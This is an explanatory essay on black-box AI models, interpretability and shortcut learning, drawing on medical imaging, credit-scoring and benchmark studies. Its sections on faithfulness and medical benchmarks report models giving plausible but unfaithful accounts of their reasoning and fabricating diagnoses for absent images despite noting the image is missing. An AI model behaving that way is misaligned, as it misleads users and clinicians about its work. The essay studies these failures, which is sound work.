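# Black-box AI models and the problem of showing one's work

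## What does it mean that an AI model does not show its work?

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a question or a medical scan, into an output, such as an answer or a diagnosis. Many of the most capable models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the input and the output but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to work out those hidden steps or to build models whose steps people can follow from the start.

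Schools have an older and simpler version of the problem. A pupil asked to work out 17 × 24 writes only 408. The answer is right, but the marker cannot tell whether the pupil added 340 to 68, remembered the result, or copied it from a neighbour. The missing steps matter more when the answer is wrong. If the pupil writes only 398, the method may have been sound, with one carrying error that gave 17 × 4 = 58, but the marker cannot see that. British teachers call the written steps the pupil's "working". Applied to an AI model, the word means the steps or reasons that lead from a question to an answer.

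Examination boards disagree about whether a correct answer should get marks without working. AQA (2014), an English board, told its markers to give full marks for a correct answer unless the question had asked for working or the answer had beyond doubt come from incorrect working. The Scottish board, SQA, tells its markers to give no mark for a correct answer without working unless the instructions for that question make an exception. AQA's rule seems reasonable if wrong methods rarely give right answers, but SQA's makes more sense if the examiner also wants to know how the pupil would do on the next question. Much of the argument about black-box models is similarly about whether correct answers are enough evidence of a sound method.

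### What a neural network computes

Most of the models that people call black boxes are neural networks, which consist of many small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one extra number (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to produce its activation. The units form layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with every input.

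Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give an example small enough to do by hand. Take two switches, x1 and x2, each of them off (0) or on (1). The network should output 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, a task that logicians call "exclusive or". A single unit of the simplest kind cannot do this, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Such a unit in effect draws one straight line through the square of possible inputs and gives one answer on each side of it, and no straight line puts the two mixed cases on one side and the two matching cases on the other. The task needs an intermediate step, which two "hidden" units between input and output can supply:

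h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The function max(0, …) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network has only four possible inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a small table.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A person can read these numbers as a reason. The unit h1 counts the switches that are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both are on. Anyone who understands this can predict every answer and say why it is right. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the two mixed cases produce the same pair of hidden values, 1 and 0. From the hidden layer onwards, the network therefore has no information about which switch was on.

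This network has nine parameters, counting two biases of zero, and the textbook specifies them all. In real networks, training sets the parameters automatically. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with more examples, a very large number of times. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, compares the result to a box with millions of knobs. Nobody writes down the rule that the knobs end up expressing. Ordinary training rewards low error, whether or not a person could read the settings as "count, then correct".

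A language model is a neural network that takes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The software repeats these steps for each token, even in a long essay.

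A language model answers questions by predicting likely continuations of the text. Its training text contains many questions followed directly by their answers, so a good model gives "Charles" a high probability after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "Darwin" after "Charles". Developers strengthen this pattern with further training on questions and instructions. If a user types "17 × 24 =", the likeliest continuation may well be 408. The model does a very large calculation to produce those three digits, but none of it appears on the screen, so the user is in much the same position as a teacher marking an answer that a student gave without any working.

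### Why printing every number does not help

Anyone who has a network's file can print all of its parameters and record every activation, whereas a teacher marking a pupil's answer has no such access to the pupil's thinking.

A full printout of a model's parameters and activations would be too long for a person to read, and it would not look like an explanation. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta has released for download, has 405 billion parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions. Someone who read Llama's parameters at one per second would need just under 13,000 years and would not come across anything that looks like a reason. They would also have to read the activations, which the model computes anew for each token. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that a truly honest explanation would trace every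 firing of every node, and that the resulting trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". Developers are in no better position than outsiders. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its Claude models learn in training lie in billions of computations per word and "arrive inscrutable to us".

A model's size is only one reason it may be opaque to someone. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people easily confuse.

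Secrecy is the most familiar reason an AI model does not show its work. A company or government keeps the model to itself to protect an investment or to stop people from gaming it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how borrowers can game a credit score by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, which raises the score without making them more able to repay.

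A model can also be opaque to people who lack the expertise to understand it. A lender could give a rejected applicant the complete scoring formula, but someone who has never studied statistics would learn little from it, even if a statistician might understand it in minutes.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of the computation itself, which even an expert with full access can't follow. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching people or hiring a statistician addresses lack of expertise, but neither does much about scale and form. Llama's parameters are public and plenty of experts have them, yet the parameters don't explain how the model reaches its answers. A law that forced other companies to publish their parameters would give researchers more to work on, but it would not by itself reveal the reasoning behind a model's answers.

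"Scale" and "form" are also separate issues, and Lipton has a test for each. For scale, he asks whether a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The two-switch network passes easily. For form, he asks whether each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, as h1 does when read as a count. A model can pass one test and fail the other. A rulebook of ten thousand clear rules has readable parts but is too long for anyone to hold in mind. A small network with odd-looking weights may take only a minute to calculate, even though its individual parts have no intuitive meaning. Large networks usually fail both tests. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Even a programmer would learn little from its parameters one by one, because whatever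 drives a move is spread over a vast number of connections.

A model is a black box if a person cannot follow it, whether or not it is a neural network. Lipton argues that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules, although trees and lists have a better reputation for transparency. A model simple enough in form for a person to follow is called an interpretable model.

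### Three things people call the working

If both switches are on and the network outputs 0, someone who asks why might want any of at least three things.

One thing the model does not show is which inputs decided the answer. Turning off either switch changes the output to 1, so both mattered. Researchers can score how much each input contributed to one answer, and they call each score an attribution. For a text or a picture, they often display the scores as a heat map over the words or pixels.

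The second is the internal steps, in which h1 came to 2, h2 came to 1, and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The third is reasoning in words, such as "both switches are on, and the rule requires exactly one".

A black-box model does not show which inputs mattered, what steps it took, or what reasons support its decision, and these are not interchangeable. A customer whose loan application was rejected probably wants to know which entries on the form counted against it. An engineer repairing the model wants the steps. Someone contesting the decision needs reasons that meet a fairly demanding standard. Lipton, writing about European plans for a right to explanation, concluded that a useful explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they do. A heat map alone makes no such claims and provides no way to change the decision.

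Each kind also leaves things out, even in a network this small. With both switches on, turning off either x1 or x2 alone raises the output by 1, but turning off both leaves it unchanged. No pair of separate scores, one for each switch, can add up to these results, because each switch's effect depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that heat maps rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and it fails in this two-switch network.

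### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of any of these kinds may be false, and the switches can show how a false one gets past a careful reader. Here is another network for the same task:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

The difference network measures how far apart the two switches are. Like the counting network, it gives the right answer in all four cases. But if we replace the switches with dimmers and set both to one half, the counting network gets h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and outputs 1, while the difference network outputs 0. The two networks were doing different computations, which the four original answers could not have shown.

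Suppose someone who has seen only those four answers from the counting network says that it checks whether the switches differ. This explanation is simple, sensible and consistent with all four answers, but it does not describe how this network works. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

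They consider it dangerous to confuse a plausible explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, since the judge would be better off with no explanation and aware of not knowing how the model reached its prediction.

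Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot identify unfaithful explanations by reading them carefully. A reader who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already have to understand the model, and would not need the explanation. When readers judge an explanation, they are reporting how convincing they find it.

An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it accurately reports the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would misreport the model's reasoning every time. They admit that the case is artificial, but a milder version can occur wherever explanations happen to look better on the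 questions that the model gets right.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the tests for faithfulness in the literature rest on a few mostly unstated assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. The switch networks suggest caution here. If "the same predictions" means only the same answers on the four cases tested, a faithful method should explain the two networks differently.

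Researchers who strictly test whether an explanation is faithful to a model's computation nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to continue, because an explanation short enough for people to understand loses information and must be wrong somewhere. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the method, the model and the kind of input. That seems the right standard for large models, although it makes claims harder to check, because someone has to decide what an explanation is for and how faithful it must be for that purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measures for others to work out.

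Explanations also differ in where they come from. Lipton contrasts transparency, where people can see how the model itself works, with post-hoc explanation, where a separate step produces an account of the answer after the model has been built. He describes one system in which a model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce explanations from human players, so, as Lipton notes, its words may not have described the first model's choices at all. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on existing models, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

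An explanation can be faithful or merely plausible whether it is built in or post-hoc. If the observer of the four answers had guessed "it counts", that would have been true of the counting network. A built-in explanation can also mislead. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that govern how strongly the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as a post-hoc method.

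### Where the comparison with a pupil breaks down

Pupils learn to write their working for a marker, in shared notation and in steps the marker can check. A neural network's internal steps have no intended reader. Training shapes them only through their effect on the output, so they need not correspond to human concepts or follow an order that people would find natural. The phrase "not showing its work" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the model is withholding a readable explanation. A large network may contain no such explanation, only a computation that somebody would have to translate.

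A teacher who sees a correct answer with no working can give the pupil the benefit of the doubt, because teachers have long experience of how pupils go right and wrong. Most pupils who write the correct product of two numbers did multiply them. It is harder to give an AI model the same benefit of the doubt, because people have much less experience of how a network can reach a right answer, and less reason to assume that its methods resemble their own.

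The most important difference between a pupil and a language model appears when someone asks for the missing steps. A marker can ask the pupil "how did you get that?" A user can ask a language model the same question and get a fluent reply that splits 24 into 20 and 4, multiplies and adds. But the model produces this reply the way it produced the first answer, as a series of probable next tokens, this time following a text that already contains the question, the 408 and the request for an explanation. Schoolbook explanations of multiplication are common in training text, so one is a probable continuation whether or not the network computed 408 in anything like that way. The reply may be faithful to the original computation, but nothing in the process guarantees it, and the user now has two outputs to check instead of one. Text that a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought,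 is a somewhat different case, because the model then generates the answer from a context that includes the reasoning.

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet in practice. A pupil can copy the answer 408 from a neighbour and invent the working afterwards. Honest people may do something similar without knowing it. Lipton points out that humans may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He mentions admissions decisions in which praise for "leadership" or "originality" has disguised racial or gender discrimination. Human explanations are also mostly post-hoc, and there are the same reasons to doubt their faithfulness.

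In one respect, a network is easier to examine than a pupil. A researcher who has the network's file can rerun it as often as necessary with one digit of the question changed, whereas a marker cannot return a pupil to the moment before the answer. The researcher can also set a single activation to a different value and see whether the answer changes. In the counting network, holding h2 at zero while both switches are on changes the output from 0 to 2. This is direct evidence that h2 supplies the correction, and it does not depend on anybody's account of how the network works.

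## Why does the working matter if the answer is right?

The working matters because people usually plan to use an AI model on cases where nobody knows the answer yet. A model's past right answers are weak evidence about those cases if its method only works on familiar ones. The working can reveal whether the method is sound. It can also help an engineer find the fault after a wrong answer, and it gives a person affected by a decision something specific to dispute.

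A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the test data but is not a sound reason for them. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts seemed to confirm that he could. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to small cues in the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, uses "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for a model's reliance on a shortcut.

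If the same people had asked the horse more questions, they would only have got more right answers. Pfungst showed that the horse wasn't counting by changing something that wouldn't have mattered if it were.

### The tag in the corner of the picture

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers, programs that name the kinds of object in a photograph. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics about small patches of the picture. The researchers tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. On horses, the network scored 81.60 and the older model 80.45, where 100 would mean ranking every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The difference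 was not statistically significant.

Heat maps showed which parts of a picture contributed to the answer "horse". The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some pictures the older model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test data had such a tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL competition had overlooked the tags for years. Few people look through ten thousand photographs, and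 nobody saw a reason to when the score was 80.

Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of their collection, but that did not reveal the problem here because some of the held-back horse pictures had the same tags. Photographs from another source would probably have lowered the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the model to miss horses in real use, though they did not measure how many. The drop might have been modest, since most horse pictures had no tag and the model also relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding show. Without an explanation of the model's decisions, developers could easily have blamed a slightly lower score on harder photographs.

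The neural network also used a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues used software to sort its heat maps into groups, and found that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips that an earlier processing step had added to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye. Even a fresh test set might not have changed the score, because new photographs of aeroplanes in flight, padded in the same way, would have had the same blue strips.

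### X-rays from other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that appeared to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind using data assembled in the usual way. The positive X-rays came from a repository of 408 images, many cropped from scientific papers, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Since the two groups shared no source, a model could get every answer right by recognising where a picture came from.

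The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test, so their X-rays might have shown less disease. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models did no better. The researchers also trained models on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays came from one region. Those models also did much worse on X-rays from other sources.

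Heat maps, which suggested what the models were using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and, frequently, the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Hospitals use different styles of letter. In one pair of X-rays, putting the positive picture's marker on the negative picture multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided them by about 280. The researchers also swapped a thousand random patches of the same size in each picture, and at most four of them had as large an effect.

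In this case, testing at a new hospital exposed a fault without any explanation of how the model worked, but it probably did not expose the whole fault, because some shortcuts work at the new hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well at other hospitals as at the one that supplied its training data. If more men than women test positive everywhere, using sex to predict COVID-19 will raise a model's score at any hospital, although sex is not a sign of disease in the lungs. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, and that a good score at a new hospital was not enough to rule out shortcuts.

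An earlier study of pneumonia suggests how much a model can gain from knowing the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their model, trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, scored 0.931 on other patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients from a third. Ranking the patients in the first test only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861.

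The problem is common but avoidable. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the original source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. Those figures are modest, but a hospital could plan around them. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that respond only to a property such as sharpness or contrast, and so should do no better than chance at identifying COVID-19 patients. They did better than chance on COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not on three datasets that medical professionals had curated. External testing is still necessary. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) again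 found that models scored well on data from their original source and poorly on data from elsewhere, whatever the design of the network.

It is unclear whether the COVID-19 models harmed anyone. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals had laboratory tests.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can also be dangerous because it has learned a true pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.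 The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Another model, made of readable rules, had changed their minds. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and doctors regard them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

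The team inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same patients as another model that had learned it and was more accurate. Nobody found the pattern inside the network itself, but the inference seems safe, particularly as the logistic regression had learned it too. The team knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women may also have received especially careful treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home as well.

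This worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, whose answer is a sum of separate parts that a person can inspect, on data from the same project. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model showed the asthma pattern and a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain. Caruana later mentioned heart disease as well. The old rules had included neither chest pain nor heart disease, so the readable model of the 1990s had revealed only part of the problem.

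More test data would have made matters worse in this case by increasing everyone's confidence. Data from any hospital that treated asthmatic patients quickly would have confirmed the prediction. Only data from asthmatic patients who did not get prompt care could refute it, and doctors cannot ethically withhold care to collect that data. A careful statistician might have foreseen the problem by asking how treatment had affected the recorded deaths. But that means asking about every group that might get special treatment, whereas the team could read the rule and see which group to ask about.

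Caruana points out that the same prediction would suit an insurance company estimating its costs, since asthmatic patients with pneumonia do die less often under normal care. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how people use the prediction, and a test that compares predictions with recorded deaths cannot take that into account.

### Medical answers without the picture

Current models can answer exam questions about medical images, and developers often report the scores as evidence that the models understand the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question originally had a short case history, one or more images and several possible answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of their six models.

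| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 | 67.56 | 86.59 | 82.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 | 65.01 | 84.84 | 74.93 |
| o3 | 80.89 | 67.03 | 84.75 | 82.65 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 | 37.28 | 69.90 | 68.90 |

These figures do not prove that the models ignore the images they are given, since a good doctor could also answer some of the questions from the case history. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of them right. GPT-5 got 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without. GPT-4o got only 3.4% without the images, mostly because it declined to answer, which was the better response even though it lowered the score.

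Much of the help seems to have come from the wording of the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the level of chance. In 40 questions, they also swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which changed the right answer but not the text. GPT-5's score on these questions fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It was evidently using the images, since it found the new answer about half the time, but less dependably than its original score suggested. Gu and colleagues accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

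Studies from 2026 have found the same problem in newer models and on other tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that they kept 70–80% of their scores on average without the images. They also trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On a test set that the benchmark's creators had kept private, it beat every leading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. New questions from the same source would therefore not have revealed the fault, but removing the images did so immediately and required no access to the inside of the model.

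As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues proposed discarding every question that any of the models being compared could answer without seeing the image. Only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks remained. GPT-5.1's score on one of them, a microscopy test, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, but its score on a general academic test fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%. The method also removes easy questions and questions that models guessed correctly by luck, so these drops probably overstate how much of the original scores came from shortcuts.

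Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for specific clues that models might be using to reach the right answer. Across 13 set-ups of openly available models, accuracy was 62.63% with the complete question, 53.96% without the images, and 29.71% with only the answer options. One clue was length, since the right option in a badly written exam is often the longest. When the researchers evened out the lengths in 306 questions with this flaw, without changing the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. An unchanged total can also be misleading. In *JMed48k* (2026), a study of Japanese medical licensing questions, removing the images changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of the paired questions, although the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

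*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested three models with a prompt that asked for a diagnosis and said an image was attached when none was. For a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 trials. When Vohra changed the words to "skin lesion", it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still filled in the diagnosis field. GPT-5.4 produced diagnoses for every patient description Vohra tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced any. The false statement about an attachment makes this a harsh test, but a failed upload in a hospital could create much the same situation.

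Developers can reduce this behaviour with training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the rate of answers based on missing or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures involved a real scan of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was good.

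### Finding the fault after a wrong answer

When a model gives a wrong answer, its users know something needs fixing, but they may not know what. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), he would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera and his responses, and then let it steer. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

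The bridge was, in effect, a test on new data, and it exposed the fault without any explanation. But the swerve could have had many causes. Pomerleau went back to the laboratory, extensively tested how the network responded to different visual stimuli, and found that it had been using the grass at the side of the road to judge the road's direction. The bridge had no grassy edges.

The cause matters because it determines what to do next. If Pomerleau had known only that the vehicle swerved at a bridge, the obvious remedy would have been more practice on bridges. That might have left the same fault in tunnels or on city streets with no grass. Knowing about the grass, he could instead have the vehicle practise on roads with many kinds of edge, and he could predict where it was likely to fail next.

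The COVID-19 researchers were in a similar position once they knew about the markers. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while better data had a sizeable one. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. A developer who had seen only the drop in the score might have spent months on a new network.

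Pomerleau and the COVID-19 team located these faults by finding out which parts of the input mattered, without a complete account of the networks' calculations.

### Disputing a decision

Someone affected by a decision needs to know whether that particular decision is right, and a model's average accuracy is little help. Suppose a credit model is right about 95 applicants in 100. A rejected applicant still can't tell whether they are one of the other five, or whether the company has an old address or someone else's debt on file. Testing the model on thousands of new applicants would not settle their case either.

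In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that the customer asked for meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, to understand the basis for the calculation and correct it if necessary.

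An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to provide this information or at least to explain properly why it could not. Another court had to enforce that decision, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company must do. The CJEU's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the customer would not find it concise or intelligible. It could be appropriate instead to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

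For black-box models, the words "actually applied" appear to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, such as a standard letter about low income when income made no difference. A company can also check the court's suggestion about different data, even for a model that nobody can read, by changing an entry and running the assessment again. If the score rises sharply when the company deletes an unpaid bill that the customer never owed, the customer has clear grounds for a complaint.

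Such an account would help less with a complaint that the rule itself is unfair. A customer might learn that a different postcode would have produced a better score without learning why the model gives postcodes any weight. The company may also object that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU held that national law cannot make this a general reason to refuse access. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

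## Can an answer be trusted without its working?

People can reasonably trust an answer without its working if the method behind it has done well on enough similar cases, or if they can check the answer itself. Medicine often relies on a record of success, while mathematics relies on checking. For many questions people ask AI models, both the record and the available checks are weak.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

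Doctors came to trust aspirin for pain and lithium for stabilising moods because patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding how it worked, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain after decades of use.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. He reasoned that medicine often knows little about causes, and that in those cases a theory about why a treatment should work is weaker evidence than a trial of whether it does. One of his examples is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another example is a trial in which people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers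 hoped would protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

London also points out that the alternative to a black-box model is often a doctor, whose judgement is partly opaque too. Patients rarely match the people in a trial exactly, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and much else, and they can't always say how. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a readable model misses more cases of a disease than a black box does, choosing the readable one harms patients.

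This argument does not justify trusting a model just because it has a high score. London wanted regulators to restrict each model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The tests should cover several datasets, which would have ruled out the COVID-19 models that failed on X-rays from other hospitals. They should also include trials that compare the model with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients.

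London also disagrees with the usual lesson drawn from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. London thinks the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who needs care when it had been tested only on predicting who dies under ordinary care. This seems right, but it leaves open how the team would have noticed the error in time without a readable model.

### How far a good record reaches

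Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument in 2021 using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people are justified in believing what they see in good light even if they know nothing about the retina. Similarly, a doctor could be justified in believing a model's answer because the model is reliable, without following its calculations. The doctor would still need grounds for thinking it reliable, such as test results and a history of successful use. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* applies reliabilism to the doctor's belief that the system is trustworthy, using the example of a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care.

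The main objection is that people measure reliability under known conditions and then rely on it under new ones. Suppose a model reads 950 of 1,000 test scans correctly. Standard statistics put its true accuracy between about 93% and 96%, but only for scans from the same source as the test scans. The calculation gives no range for scans from a different machine.

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, and some types are more reliable than others. One of the COVID-19 models was reliable at reading X-rays from its original sources but unreliable at reading X-rays in general. A doctor with a new X-ray has to decide which description applies, and can't do so from the accuracy figures. The answer depends on whether the new X-ray differs from those in the original sources in a way that affects the model's output, which is hard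 to judge without some idea of what the model responds to.

A defender of London could reply that drugs have the same problem, since doctors prescribe them to people who were not in the trial. That is true, but doctors know a lot about which differences between patients tend to matter, such as kidney disease or pregnancy. Few would have guessed that the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray affected a model's predictions. The reliabilist's best answer is probably to retest the model whenever conditions change and to keep checking its results in use. This works well if errors come to light quickly and do little harm.

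The charge of lethal prejudice also faces a practical objection. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Suppose doctors alone are right in 85 cases out of 100, a black box in 95 and an interpretable model in 92. Doctors who follow the black box in a random half of cases and ignore it in the rest will be right in about 90, while doctors who always follow the interpretable model will be right in 92. These numbers are invented, and doctors might learn to trust the black box once they had seen its results. But the example shows that the more accurate model does not automatically help more patients.

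### Answers that are cheap to check

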